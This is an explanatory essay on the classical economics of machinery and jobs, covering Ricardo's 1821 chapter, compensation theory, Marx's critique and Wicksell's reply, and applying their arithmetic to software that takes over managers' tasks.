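# Machines, Managers and the Labour-Hour: Classical Economic Arguments and the Evidence

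## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Economists have argued for two centuries about what happens to workers when machines take over their work. Some have held that machinery can leave part of the workforce permanently unemployed. Others have replied that cheaper goods, new investment and new trades eventually create work for the same people. The dispute began over factory machinery in Britain and now extends to software that drafts reports, draws up shifts and rates staff. This software affects managers, whose job is mainly to direct, coordinate and take responsibility for other people's work. It is much less clear what a machine would have to do to replace a manager than to replace a weaver.

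David Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* was published in 1817, but its chapter "On Machinery", in which Ricardo announced a change of mind, was added in the third edition of 1821. Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed mechanical computers, published *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* in 1832. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* came out in 1859 and the first volume of Karl Marx's *Capital* in 1867. Marx could therefore use natural selection as a picture of economic competition, which Ricardo and Babbage could not do when they wrote these books.

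### Four questions in one

People who ask whether machines destroy jobs may be asking any of these:

1. Does the machine take over tasks? A task is one piece of work within a job, such as checking an invoice or approving leave. Displacement is the loss of work to a machine in the tasks that the machine takes over.
2. Does the occupation disappear? An occupation is a recognised bundle of tasks that employers hire people to do, of the kind a census lists.
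3. Does total employment fall, counting every occupation and industry together?
4. Do the displaced people do well afterwards, in pay, in the use of their skills, and in where they have to live?

Suppose an accounts office buys software that checks invoices. The answer to the first question is yes as soon as the software works. The occupation may still survive, because clerks also chase missing paperwork and argue with suppliers. If the office does dismiss clerks, total employment may hold steady, because its customers now have money to spend on other things, which somebody has to produce. Even then, a dismissed clerk of fifty-five may end up in a worse-paid job two hours away. Conversely, total employment might fall while the people who lost their jobs retire on good pensions.

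Occupations also disappear without a machine taking over the work. The economist James Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, gives the example of American boardinghouse keepers, whose customers dwindled. He also separates the third and fourth questions, warning that moves into new occupations could be highly disruptive even if the overall employment rate stays high.

The same care applies to managers. An office manager whose software now writes the rota has lost a task. She may spend the spare hours training people, or her employer may give her a second team or dismiss her.

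### Hours, output and demand

The labour-hour, one hour of one person's work, makes it possible to count all this. For any occupation,

hours worked = output × labour-hours per unit of output.

This identity holds by definition. It shows why a labour-saving machine need not reduce the amount of labour people sell. The machine lowers the hours needed per unit, but total hours also depend on output.

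A hypothetical firm checks 800 invoices a week for other companies. Each invoice takes a clerk half an hour, so the firm needs 400 hours of work a week, or ten clerks working forty hours each. Software then cuts the time per invoice by 80 per cent, to six minutes. The firm now needs only 80 hours, or two clerks, to check the same 800 invoices. To keep all ten clerks busy, it must check 4,000 invoices a week, five times as many as before.

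Whether customers will send the firm five times as many invoices depends partly on price. Suppose a clerk costs £20 an hour, wages are the firm's only cost, and competition forces the firm to pass on the whole saving. The price of checking an invoice then drops from £10 to £2. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. At an elasticity of one, an 80 per cent price cut brings five times as much business, not 80 per cent more, because the increases compound. It takes about 160 successive cuts of one per cent to lower a price by 80 per cent, and the quantity grows at each step. If the elasticity stays constant throughout, the firm's week changes as follows.

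| Elasticity | Invoices a week | Labour-hours a week | Full-time clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 800 | 400 | 10 |
| 0 | 800 | 80 | 2 |
| 0.5 | about 1,790 | about 180 | 4 to 5 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 400 | 10 |
| 1.5 | about 8,940 | about 890 | 22 |

In Bessen's derivation of the general rule, output is *A* × *L*, where *L* is labour and *A* is output per unit of labour. In a competitive market, with labour as the only cost, the price is the wage divided by *A*. If *A* rises by one per cent and wages stay the same, the price falls by one per cent, customers buy *ε* per cent more (*ε* being the elasticity of demand), and each unit takes one per cent less labour. Employment therefore changes by about *ε* − 1 per cent, so it grows if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below.

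Demand is elastic when the old price had shut out many uses. Bessen takes the idea from the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who wrote in 1844 about the price of stone. When stone gets cheaper, its existing buyers gain, and other people start to use it in place of brick or wood, or to pave roads. Once people use stone nearly everywhere they want it, a further price cut adds little to sales. Demand for an industry's product can therefore start elastic and become inelastic, so the same kind of machine may add jobs in one decade and remove them in another. A machine can also bring in customers by improving quality or speeding up delivery.

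The break-even elasticity is one only if the price falls in the same proportion as the labour-hours per unit of output. Suppose the invoice firm also has £15 of costs per invoice, for rent and equipment, which the software does not change. The price now falls from £25 to £17, or 32 per cent, but output must still rise fivefold to keep ten clerks. That requires an elasticity of about 4.2. This matters for managers because their pay is a small part of the price of most things. Customers will not buy much more bread because a bakery chain's area managers spend less time on rotas. Demand for managers therefore depends mostly on how much managing the employer wants.

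If the software needs no clerk, hours per unit are zero, and so are hours worked, however many invoices come in. Elasticity therefore matters only while automation is partial, as Bessen states. The identity measures hours, not people, so the same 400 hours could employ ten clerks for 40 hours each or 12.5 clerks for 32.

### What managers do, and how many a firm needs

Invoices are easy to count and managing is not. Henry Mintzberg (1975), in *The Manager's Job*, a classic article on managerial work, distinguished ten roles and sorted them into three groups, interpersonal, informational and decisional, as Morag Barrett recounts in *Managerial Roles And Mindsets* (2016). American labour law has a catalogue of its own in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 541.102 Management*, which runs from interviewing recruits and setting their pay to controlling stock and monitoring legal compliance. For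 thinking about machines a shorter list will do. Managers

- assign work, settling who does what, by when and with which equipment;
- pass information up and down, turning the plans of their superiors into instructions and the team's results into reports;
- handle exceptions, the complaints, breakdowns and odd cases that the routine does not cover;
- judge people, when they hire, appraise, promote and discipline;
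- decide, for example on budgets and methods of work;
- carry responsibility for what their people do.

Responsibility differs from the others because it is more a relation to other people than a piece of work. OpenStax's *Authority Establishing Organizational Relationships*, a textbook chapter, describes authority as moving down an organisation and accountability as moving up it, so a manager answers to someone higher for the actions of subordinates. Software can produce a rota quickly, but that doesn't settle who is accountable if the rota leaves the night shift two people short.

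The number of managers an organisation needs depends on its span of control, the number of people who report directly to one manager. A warehouse company of 100 people might have one director, three department heads, twelve team leaders (four to each department head) and 84 front-line workers (seven to each team leader). Its spans are three, four and seven. A layer is one level of rank between the top and the front line, so this company has two, the department heads and the team leaders. All fifteen people in them are middle managers, meaning managers who report to another manager and have people reporting to them. Some writers use the term only for those who manage other managers, which would leave only the three department heads.

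Now suppose the company removes the team leaders and puts seven department heads in charge of twelve front-line workers each. The same 84 workers now have eight managers above them instead of sixteen, and one layer instead of two. A span of twelve is close to the American average of 12.1 reported by the polling company Gallup for 2025. But according to HR Brew's *Middle managers are feeling the pressure of flattened corporate structures* (2026), which draws on the same polling, 66 per cent of managers oversee fewer than ten people, and the 13 per cent who oversee 25 or more pull the average up.

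The hours identity also applies to this company if an hour of front-line work is treated as the unit that managers manage. On a forty-hour week, the sixteen managers work 640 hours for 3,360 front-line hours, or about eleven minutes of managing per hour of front-line work. The eight managers work under six minutes per hour. To keep all sixteen employed at the new rate, the company would need twice as many front-line workers. By the same identity, managers can also lose work without any management software. If robots halve the front line to 42 people and spans stay the same, the company needs only half as many team leaders.

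### Who counts as a manager

Much of the evidence about managers rests on official statistics, which may define managers differently than a reader expects. American federal agencies sort all paid work with the Standard Occupational Classification, whose 2018 edition has 867 detailed occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* distinguishes a job, which is the set of activities one person performs, from an occupation, which groups many similar jobs. The job title "Coronary Care Unit Staff Nurse", for example, belongs to the occupation of registered nurse. Statisticians classify people by the work they do, and put someone in the management group if that person is "primarily engaged in planning and the directing of resources". A sales manager who also sells is classified by the activity that requires more skill, or by the one that takes more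 time if both require equal skill.

Supervisors mostly fall outside the management group. In fields such as nursing, engineering, law and teaching, they usually count as members of the profession they supervise. In sales, office work, construction, production and transport, people who spend at least 80 per cent of their time supervising go into a "first-line supervisor" category within the same field, and those who spend less count as workers. The warehouse company's twelve team leaders would most likely be classed as first-line supervisors, so a statistician would count only four of the company's sixteen managers.

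The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Preliminary 2018 SOC Detailed Definitions* (2016) also put legislators and farmers in the management group, though few people would think of them as managers and a farmer may have no employees. The definitions leave out project management specialists, who coordinate a project's schedule, staffing and budget. The Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counts 1.07 million of these specialists and 812,210 first-line supervisors in construction, who are also outside the management group.

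Even with one classification, the number of managers depends on whom the survey asks. That release, which rests on a survey of employers, puts 11.1 million people in management occupations in May 2025, about one worker in fourteen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status* (2026), which rests on a monthly survey of households, gives 21.2 million for the third quarter of 2026, about one in eight. The figures are over a year apart, but that cannot explain a gap of ten million. The employer survey omits the self-employed, partners in unincorporated firms and most of agriculture, and so nearly all farmers. The household survey includes these people, but it works from a brief description of each person's duties, and coders usually cannot go back to ask for more. Some respondents are probably counted as managers because of how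 they describe themselves. A change in the number of managers is therefore meaningful only within one survey.

Job titles are a worse guide still, and in the United States employers have a reason to inflate them. The Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on overtime pay, lets a firm avoid paying overtime to managers whose salary is above a set threshold. *Too Many Managers* (Lauren Cohen, Gurun and Ozel, 2023) found that the use of managerial titles jumps almost fivefold just above that threshold. One of the titles was "Director of First Impression", for a job otherwise equivalent to that of a front-desk clerk. Cohen and colleagues estimate that a firm saves roughly 13.5 per cent of compensation costs on each such "manager". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 541.2 Job titles insufficient*, a title alone cannot establish that an employee is exempt from overtime, but a researcher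 who counts titles in payrolls or job advertisements relies on the title alone. If a hotel renamed its Directors of First Impression as clerks, the count would show fewer managers, though the same people would be doing the same work for the same number of hours.

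## Ricardo, Marx and whether displaced workers are re-employed

Everyone in the nineteenth-century machinery debate agreed that a machine could put workers in one trade out of work. They disagreed about what followed, particularly whether the machine also provided the means to employ those workers again somewhere in the economy.

### Ricardo before 1821

For most of his career Ricardo believed that displaced workers would be re-employed. He imagined a machine that let the same workers make four times as many stockings in a country that wanted only twice as many. Half the stocking-makers would lose their places, but the capital that had paid them would still exist, and its owner, wanting a return on it, would hire people to make something else. Ricardo expected these new goods to find buyers because he agreed with Adam Smith that the desire for clothes, houses and furniture, unlike the desire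 for food, has no limit. He concluded that wages would not fall, goods would be cheaper, and the only harm would be the inconvenience of changing trades.

According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery "did not lessen the ...". Recent experience supported him, since spinning machines had made yarn so cheap that hand weaving expanded and took in many of the former spinners.

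In the 1821 chapter, Ricardo kept this opinion for landlords and capitalists but withdrew it for workers. He wrote that he had mistakenly assumed that a country's gross produce grew whenever its net produce did. He used "gross produce" for everything available in a year for wages, profit and rent, and "net produce" for the part that goes to profit and rent. He now thought that the net produce could grow while the gross produce shrank, and the gross produce limits how many people a country can employ.

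### The £20,000 example

The capitalist in Ricardo's example both farms and manufactures necessaries, so he produces the goods his workers live on. His £20,000 of capital consists of £7,000 in fixed capital (buildings and tools) and £13,000 in circulating capital (a stock of food and necessaries to support his workers). The usual rate of profit is 10 per cent.

In an ordinary year the capitalist pays £13,000 in wages, and his workers spend all of it buying food and necessaries from him. During the year they make new goods worth £15,000. Of these, £13,000 worth replaces his stock, and he consumes the remaining £2,000 as profit. Gross produce is £15,000, net produce is £2,000, and he can begin the next year as before.

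The next year he sets half his men to build a machine. He still pays everyone, so nobody has lost a job yet. The half who stay on ordinary work make only £7,500 worth of food and necessaries, while the others make a machine worth £7,500. The capitalist is as rich as ever. He takes his usual £2,000 out of the food and necessaries, which leaves £5,500 to pay wages in the third year.

| | Ordinary year | Year of building | With the machine |
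|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capital at the start | £7,000 | £7,000 | £14,500 |
| Stock for wages at the start | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessaries made | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine made | none | £7,500 | none |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

At £50 a year, a wage Ricardo uses elsewhere in the book, £13,000 employs 260 men and £5,500 employs 110. The other 150 are out of work, and this employer no longer has a stock of food from which to pay them.

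In the third year, the capitalist's 110 men and the machine need to make only £7,500 worth of goods, enough to cover the £5,500 of wages and leave his £2,000 profit. Ricardo argues that as long as this profit is safe, it does not matter to the capitalist whether his gross income is £3,000, £10,000 or £15,000.

Measured by value, output falls by half and hours worked fall by 58 per cent, so each pound's worth of goods takes only about 15 per cent less labour than before. By the hours identity, most of the lost work comes from the fall in output, which happens because half the men spend a year making a machine instead of food.

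The employer has no reason to build the machine either, since his profit is £2,000 with or without it. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, went through the example passage by passage to find the assumptions that would make it work. In one version, the machine suits only a certain quality of land, better than the worst land in cultivation. It raises somewhat more corn than the old method, so the first farmers to use it earn extra profit until landlords take it by raising the rent. The general rate of profit stays at 10 per cent because the worst land sets it, and nothing has changed there.

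Ricardo thought the same reasoning applied to a clothier who introduces a machine. Freni and Salvadori are less sure, because if workers wear the cloth, cheaper cloth changes the rate of profit throughout the economy, and the example holds only where the old and new methods are about equally profitable. They add that such strong assumptions isolate the effect and do not make it rare, though they do not show that it is common. Ricardo himself wished to prove only that machinery may reduce the gross produce, and that workers suffer when it does.

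### How Ricardo qualified it

In the rest of the chapter, Ricardo argues that employment can recover. Because machinery makes goods cheaper, a capitalist can live as well as before on less money and save the difference. As his capital grows, he hires more people. Ricardo expected these yearly savings to create, before long, a fund larger than the gross produce originally lost, but he did not say how many years this would take. If his capitalist saved half of his profits every year and spent all the savings on wages, the £7,500 gap would close in about seven years, a long time for a dismissed labourer with children.

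Spending, as well as saving, can help re-employ displaced workers. In Freni and Salvadori's model, the landlords who collect the extra corn spend it on luxuries, which workers have to make. If making luxuries takes only labour, total employment recovers once rents rise by £8,250 a year, enough to cover £7,500 of wages plus 10 per cent profit. That is more than the machine costs. If making luxuries also takes machines, even £8,250 may not be enough.

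Ricardo preferred the rich to keep servants rather than buy furniture, because he thought keeping servants added to the demand for labour in a way that buying furniture did not. In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), the economist Nassau Senior argued that this was double counting, because a landlord who feeds his footmen is only spending their wages for them.

Ricardo qualified the example in two ways. First, he argued that inventions come gradually, so they mostly affect how people invest new savings and seldom pull existing capital out of wages. The demand for labour therefore keeps growing as capital grows, though more and more slowly relative to it. Second, a country that discouraged machines would drive capital abroad, and that capital would then employ nobody at home. So he could hold that the workers' hostility to machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error" and still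 advise governments not to act on it.

Readers disagree about Ricardo's view. Hollander (2019), in *Retrospectives*, observes that Ricardo seems to be on both sides of the question, sometimes within one chapter. Liu (2025), in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, reads him as thinking that lasting technological unemployment is very likely. That reading relies on the £20,000 example and gives little weight to the pages on saving. The chapter is more consistent if the example describes a sudden invention that an employer pays for with money that would otherwise have gone to wages, and the later pages describe what Ricardo thought usually happens.

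### Barton, the power loom and the long run

The idea that the demand for labour grows more slowly than capital came from John Barton, whose pamphlet on the condition of the labouring classes appeared in 1817. Marx quotes it at length in *Theories of Surplus Value*. Barton argued that only circulating capital employs people, and that fixed capital takes a growing share as industry advances. He reckoned that a piece of British muslin used at least a hundred times as much fixed capital as a similar piece made in India. He thought it conceivable that a country could put all its yearly savings into fixed capital and create no new demand for labour. Ricardo praised the pamphlet in a footnote to his new chapter, but thought that more capital always meant some additional demand for labour.

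Barton's role in changing Ricardo's mind is less certain than the footnote suggests. Barton had put his case to Ricardo by letter in 1817 and Ricardo had rejected it, so Acemoglu and Johnson think events are the likelier cause. The number of power looms in Britain rose from about 2,400 in 1813 to 14,150 in 1820, while the real wages of hand-loom weavers more than halved. From 1819 Ricardo also sat on a parliamentary committee on the Poor Laws that heard evidence of distress. The case is circumstantial, as nobody has identified the moment when he changed his mind. Both accounts may be partly right, if the news from Lancashire led him to reconsider Barton's argument.

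Ricardo also took from Barton the theory that employers buy machines because population growth makes food dearer, which raises wages and makes machines worth buying. This is the weakest part of the chapter. Fiaschi and Signorino (2024) point out in *The Ricardian System and the Industrial Revolution* that British real wages hardly rose in the first decades of the Industrial Revolution. Following the economist John Hicks, they argue that employers bought more machines because machines became cheaper once other machines made them. Employers did weigh the price of machines against the price of labour, but it was mainly the price of machines that changed. Marx had already objected that Americans had cheap food and more machinery than the English, because labour was scarce in America.

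The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues read the chapter more mildly. They say, in a passage Acemoglu and Johnson quote, that Ricardo felt higher productivity would in the long run lead to more saving and so to more demand for labour. The chapter's passages on saving support this reading. But they also report that, by many estimates, wages in the Industrial Revolution took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity. If so, Ricardo's "soon" was wrong for most of the people he was writing about.

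### Compensation theory

Ricardo's friends did not welcome the new chapter. In a June 1821 letter quoted by Fiaschi and Signorino, J. R. McCulloch, a Scottish economist and one of Ricardo's chief supporters, told him that his excess of candour had done "a very serious injury to your favourite science". McCulloch and others held what became known as compensation theory, the claim that machines which displace workers also create the means to re-employ them.

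In Senior's careful statement of the theory, wages in general depend on the fund of goods that goes to labourers and the number of labourers who share it, so a machine can lower wages only if it shrinks the fund. He accepted that the machine in Ricardo's example did this, and restated the example in numbers of men instead of pounds. Twenty men produce a year's keep for twenty-six, themselves and six others who work for the employer's own comfort. One year, ten of the twenty build a machine instead. The other ten produce keep for only thirteen that year. Every year after that, the machine and the seven men who work and repair it produce keep for thirteen.

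Senior argued that the damage came from the cost of building the machine, and that people were wrong to blame its productive power. If the employer had paid for it out of his profits, by having some of the men who worked for his comfort build it, the fund for maintaining workers would have been larger than before. Senior thought employers usually paid for machines this way, and he knew of no recorded case in which inanimate machinery had reduced a country's yearly output. British consumption of raw cotton had risen from under 100,000 pounds a year before the spinning jenny to 190 million.

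He tested the theory on a case he chose because it was unfavourable to machinery. In Birmingham he had seen a small screw that let one man cut the grooves of as many corkscrews as sixty men had cut before. People need only so many corkscrews, so some of the makers must have lost their work. But everybody who bought a corkscrew now had a little money left over, and that money hired labour somewhere else. The fund was unchanged, so a fall in corkscrew-makers' wages had to come with an equal rise in other wages.

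Marx states the theory more crudely in *Capital Volume One*. He attributes to James Mill, McCulloch, Robert Torrens, Senior and John Stuart Mill the belief that every machine which displaces workmen necessarily frees enough capital to employ "the same identical workmen". This summary is hostile. Senior argues that the general rate of wages is protected, but he promises nothing specific to the sixty corkscrew-makers. John Stuart Mill was not complacent about machines either, and Marx opens the same chapter with Mill's doubt that inventions had "lightened the day's toil of any human being". Marx's criticism still applies to the more careful version of the theory, because it concerns where the money goes.

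### Marx's carpet factory

Marx supposes a carpet factory with 100 workers at £30 a year each. Wages come to £3,000 and raw materials cost another £3,000, so the owner has £6,000 invested. He dismisses 50 workers and spends the £1,500 he saves on a machine. This frees no capital, because he still has £6,000 invested. Only £1,500 of it now pays wages. Marx describes this as turning £1,500 of variable capital, which buys labour, into constant capital, which buys machines and materials.

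Suppose the machine costs only £1,000. This frees £500, enough to hire about 16 of the 50 workers at the old wage. Marx thinks even this is too many, because new workers need materials and tools. If the owner of the £500 spends half on materials, as the carpet factory did at first, he can hire eight.

Ricardo's own book contains an argument, which Marx quotes with approval, that building a machine employs fewer people than the machine replaces. A machine that costs £5,000 and does the work of 100 men at £50 each cannot itself be the work of 100 men, because its price includes the engineer's profit. In Ricardo's figures, 85 men build it. Marx adds that a machine lasts, so its makers stay in work only if one manufacturer after another dismisses people and orders a machine.

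Some economists pointed instead to the food and clothing that the dismissed workers no longer bought. Since both the goods and the workers were still available, they reasoned, the goods would support the workers in new jobs. Marx answers that these goods were never a fund for employing the workers, who had simply bought them with their wages. When the wages stop, demand for bread and coats falls, and bakers and tailors may lose their jobs as well. As evidence that idle money and idle workers can exist at the same time, he points to the autumn of 1862, when lenders in London struggled to earn two per cent while mill workers in Lancashire had no work. The American Civil War had caused that slump by cutting off the supply of raw cotton, so it is evidence against automatic re-employment but not about the effects of machines.

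Marx's argument does not imply that machinery must reduce employment. He accepted that cheap cloth creates work in growing cotton, mining coal and shipping goods, and that entirely new trades appear, though he thought them small. The 1861 census counted 94,145 people in England and Wales working in gas, telegraphs, photography, steam navigation and railways, out of about eight million people at work. He also accepted that a mechanised trade could in time employ more people than before, and he worked out the condition under which this would happen.

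Suppose a business spends £500 a week, with £200 going on materials and equipment and £300 on wages for 300 men at £1 each. Machinery then reduces the share spent on wages to a fifth, so the same £500 employs only 100 men. To employ 300 again, the business must triple its capital to £1,500. With £2,000 it would employ 400, compared with 1,200 under the old method.

| Weekly capital | Share spent on wages | Men employed |
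|---|---|---|
| £500, before the machinery | three-fifths | 300 |
| £500, after | one-fifth | 100 |
| £1,500 | one-fifth | 300 |
| £2,000 | one-fifth | 400 |

The table works like the invoice firm's, with capital in place of customers. It also assumes that the share spent on wages stays at a fifth while the business grows. Marx expected that share to keep falling, with pauses in which factories multiplied on the same technical basis and took people on. Workers were therefore "continually both repelled and attracted". In one of his examples, growth did not make up for the jobs lost. Between 1860 and 1865, the factories in one inspector's district of northern England added 11 per cent more power-looms and employed 5½ per cent fewer people. The cotton famine happened in those same years, so machines were not the only cause.

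Marx's most durable point is about who gets the new jobs. In his notes on Ricardo, he wrote that freed labour and capital do find an opening in the long run, but that this helps those who come after the displaced workers more than the displaced workers themselves. A man trained to do one small operation is worth little outside his trade, and young people entering the labour market take the new places. Senior could still be right about average wages even if all of this is true.

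### Can lower wages bring the jobs back?

The wage does not fall in Ricardo's example or in Marx's. About a century after Ricardo, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell objected that displaced workers compete for jobs and bid wages down, and that lower wages make older, more labour-intensive methods profitable again. Employers who still use those methods hire the displaced workers. Wages fall but output does not. According to *Ricardo versus Wicksell on Job Losses and Technological Change* (Humphrey, 2004), Wicksell concluded that innovation raises the gross product and preserves jobs, and that it benefits everyone if accompanied by profit-sharing.

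A hypothetical example compares the two positions. Two farms each yield 400 × √*n* hectolitres of corn a year, where *n* is the number of labourers. Each farm employs sixteen men and raises 1,600 hectolitres. One more man would add about 50, so competition sets the wage at 50. Then a machine, whose cost the example ignores, lets the first farm raise 1,250 hectolitres with only four men. Its owner adopts the machine because he keeps 1,050 hectolitres after paying wages instead of 800, even though his farm yields less corn.

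| | Before | Machine, wage cannot fall | Machine, wage can fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men on the machine farm | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Men on the other farm | 16 | 16 | 28 |
| Men without work | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Wage (hectolitres a year) | 50 | 50 | 37.8 |
| Total corn | 3,200 | 2,850 | 3,367 |
| Total wages | 1,600 | 1,000 | 1,210 |
| Owners' share | 1,600 | 1,850 | 2,157 |

If the wage cannot fall, the result is Ricardo's, in which the net produce rises, the gross produce falls and twelve men are redundant. If it can fall, the result is Wicksell's, in which everyone works and there is more corn than before, but each man earns 24 per cent less. The owners could give back the 390 hectolitres that the workers have lost and still be better off than at the start. Competition will not make them do this, so Wicksell needs profit-sharing for both sides to gain.

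Ricardo believed that the number of workers adjusts until wages just cover subsistence, so wages cannot stay below that level because the population shrinks when they do. Samuelson (1988), in *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery*, showed that Ricardo was right on this assumption. A worthwhile invention can raise rent and interest together while wages and population fall by more, and so reduce total output. Wicksell was wrong to suppose that an efficient market could never let this happen. Samuelson vindicated Ricardo's logic, but few people now hold Ricardo's theory of population. It remains true that lower wages restore employment only if people can live on the wage at which employers would take everyone back.

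Other economists doubt that lower wages would get displaced workers re-employed even then. *Technical Change, Effective Demand and Employment*, a paper in the tradition of Keynes, argues that cheaper labour does not reliably lead firms to choose methods that use more of it, and that in the long run firms invest only as demand for their products grows. On this view, Ricardo was right that nothing automatically creates new jobs for displaced workers, and their re-employment depends on spending.

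### Horses

Ricardo added a case in which the gross produce may not fall. A farmer with 100 men finds that he would get a larger return by using the food of 50 of them to feed horses instead, so he replaces those men with horses. The farm may yield more than before, but the 50 men are redundant unless it yields enough more for him to employ them as well as the horses.

Senior, who dismissed the £20,000 example as a curiosity, took this case seriously. He describes a farm that raises food for twenty-six people. Five horses do the work of ten men but eat as much as eight, so the farm can feed only eighteen people, though more of them now work for the farmer's benefit. Senior said this was then happening in Ireland, where landlords were turning small tenancies into large farms. Ten families with horses, raising food for thirty families, might replace fifty. He trusted that better farming would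 soon make up the loss, but gave no evidence for the timing.

In the twentieth century the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that workers might go the way of farm horses, which tractors had replaced. The analogy is exact in that a horse has to be fed, so once a tractor does its work for less than the price of hay, no pay cut can keep the horse in work. Ricardo had considered the extreme case in a letter of June 1821, quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson, in which he wrote that if machines could do all the work of labour "there would be no demand for labor". Short of that, people have an advantage over horses because they can do many more kinds of work. How far the analogy holds therefore depends on how many kinds of work machines come to do for less than a person needs to live on.

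### What follows for managers

These economists wrote about stocking-makers, weavers and farmhands, but their arithmetic uses only wages, output and capital, so it applies to anyone whose employer can buy a substitute. If each manager cost £50,000 a year, the warehouse company that went from sixteen managers to eight would save £400,000 a year in pay. If it spends all of that on software to do the missing managers' work, it frees no money to hire anyone. If the software costs £250,000 a year, the remaining £150,000 would pay for three people at the same salary, and they need not be managers. The software supplier will hire some people too, but its price has to cover profit as well as wages, and it can sell the same program to a thousand warehouses.

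Ricardo's own mechanism applies less well to scheduling software, because it requires an employer to take workers away from producing necessaries to build the machine, and a company that subscribes to software doesn't do this. Marx's version, in which money moves from wages to equipment and returns to wages only as the business grows, applies with little change.

One difference between managers and carpet-makers is that overseeing was among the occupations that absorbed displaced workers in the nineteenth century. Marx listed the work of superintendence, which grew with railways and other large undertakings, among the new openings for labour, and he complained that Ricardo had forgotten the growing middle classes between workman and capitalist. If software takes over part of this work, displaced workers will have one less source of new jobs, and the managers it displaces will need other work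 too.

Liu, who applies Ricardo and Marx to generative AI, thinks this has begun. He gives the example of Amazon, where software dismissed delivery workers who missed targets, and describes this as the replacement of middle managers. But the example shows only that software took over one managerial task, judging workers whose output is easy to measure.

Even where compensation works, it may not create jobs in the old occupation. Marx calculated from the 1861 census that England and Wales had 1,208,648 domestic servants, slightly more than the number of people working in all the textile factories and mines together. A stocking-maker who became a footman counted in favour of Senior's theory because he had a job, though in a different occupation. Similarly, a warehouse company that dismisses eight team leaders and later hires eight drivers employs as many people as before, but half as many managers.

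## What a labour-hour is worth when a machine can do the work

Ricardo, Senior and Marx argued mostly about what happens after an employer has bought a machine. Whether he buys it depends on how many labour-hours it saves and what those hours cost him. This also limits what anyone will pay for an hour of work that a machine can do.

### Hours in a hundred pounds of cotton

Cotton spinning shows how far machines can reduce labour-hours. Marx took his figures from a lecture that a Mr Baynes of Blackburn published in 1858. Two and a half workers looked after 450 spindles on self-acting mules, spinning machines that needed little more than watching. In a sixty-hour week they spun about 366 pounds of cotton with 150 hours of labour. Marx reckoned that people at spinning wheels would have needed 27,000 hours for the same weight. Acemoglu and Johnson quote a series from the historian Stanley Chapman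 that starts earlier and gives the hours per hundred pounds. The table converts all the figures to hours per hundred pounds.

| Method | Labour-hours per 100 lb | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hand spinning, early 1700s | over 50,000 | Chapman |
| Spinning wheel | about 7,380 | Marx's assumption |
| Crompton's mule, 1780 | 2,000 | Chapman |
| Mule with 100 spindles, about 1790 | 1,000 | Chapman |
| Power-assisted mule, about 1795 | 300 | Chapman |
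| Self-acting mule, 1858 | about 41 | Marx, from Baynes |

The machine figures are reasonably consistent, since mills had sixty years after 1795 to improve the mule. But Chapman's figure for the hours needed to spin by hand is about seven times Marx's. Marx had no measurement for the wheel and assumed that a hand spinner made 13 ounces of yarn in sixty hours, as much as one mule spindle. (He gives 13 ounces as a spindle's output in ten hours, but his weekly total is right only if it took sixty.) On Chapman's figure, a hand spinner made less than two ounces in sixty hours.

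The thickness of the yarn probably accounts for part of the gap. A pound of fine yarn contains much more thread than a pound of coarse yarn, so it takes longer to spin. Baynes's mill made yarn of average thickness, but Acemoglu and Johnson, when giving Chapman's figure, mention that Indian spinners made the best yarn in the world. If his figure refers to fine thread, the two starting points are for different products. Chapman's series is the better evidence, and in it the hours fell by a factor of more than 160 within a century. Investigators have since counted hours this way for many other goods, including hundreds in an American government study of 1899.

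None of these figures includes the hours that people spent building the mule or digging its coal.

### When it pays to buy the machine

In Marx's theory of value, a good's value depends on all the labour that goes into it, including a share of the labour spent building the machines that wear out making it. A machine that takes as many hours to build as it saves only moves labour from one workshop to another, so society saves labour when the machine takes fewer hours to build than it replaces.

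An employer compares a machine's price with the wages it would replace. In Marx's theory, those wages cover only part of the workers' day, and the employer keeps what they produce in the rest. Marx assumes an even split. In his example, a steam-plough does in one hour, for threepence, the work of 66 men whose wages come to 15 shillings (180 pence). On his assumption, the men add 30 shillings of value in that hour, so threepence represents about 33 minutes of one person's labour. The plough therefore costs one-sixtieth of the men's wages and takes 1/120 of their labour time.

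With a less effective machine, the two comparisons can disagree. Marx imagines one that costs £3,000, the yearly wages of the 150 men it displaces. Suppose it lasts a year and needs no attendant. On the half-and-half assumption, the £3,000 represents 75 years of labour, while the men would have worked 150. Other prices give the following results.

| Price of the machine | Years of labour in it | Years of labour saved | Employer's gain |
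|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | 50 | 100 | £1,000 |
| £3,000 | 75 | 75 | none |
| £4,000 | 100 | 50 | loss of £1,000 |
| £6,000 | 150 | none | loss of £3,000 |

Between £3,000 and £6,000 the machine would save labour, but no employer would buy it. This range exists only if prices reflect labour in the way Marx thought, and most economists now reject that theory. The employer's rule doesn't depend on it. Heinrich (2013), in *The ‘Fragment on Machines’*, restates the rule for a machine that makes 10,000 pieces before it wears out, and so adds a ten-thousandth of its price to the cost of each. If the machine costs £50,000 and saves an hour's work on each piece, it adds £5 to the cost of each, so an employer who pays £10 an hour will buy it and one who pays £4 will not.

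Cheap labour therefore delays machines, and Marx gave examples. The English did not use an American stone-breaking machine because they paid stone-breakers so little that it would have raised costs. Women still sometimes hauled canal boats in place of horses. Mine owners turned to machinery only after Parliament stopped them from employing women and children under ten underground. In parts of the woollen trade, the Factory Acts obliged mills to run two sets of children on short shifts. Parents would not accept less pay for a child working half-time than for one working full-time, so an hour of child labour cost more and the mills replaced the children with machines.

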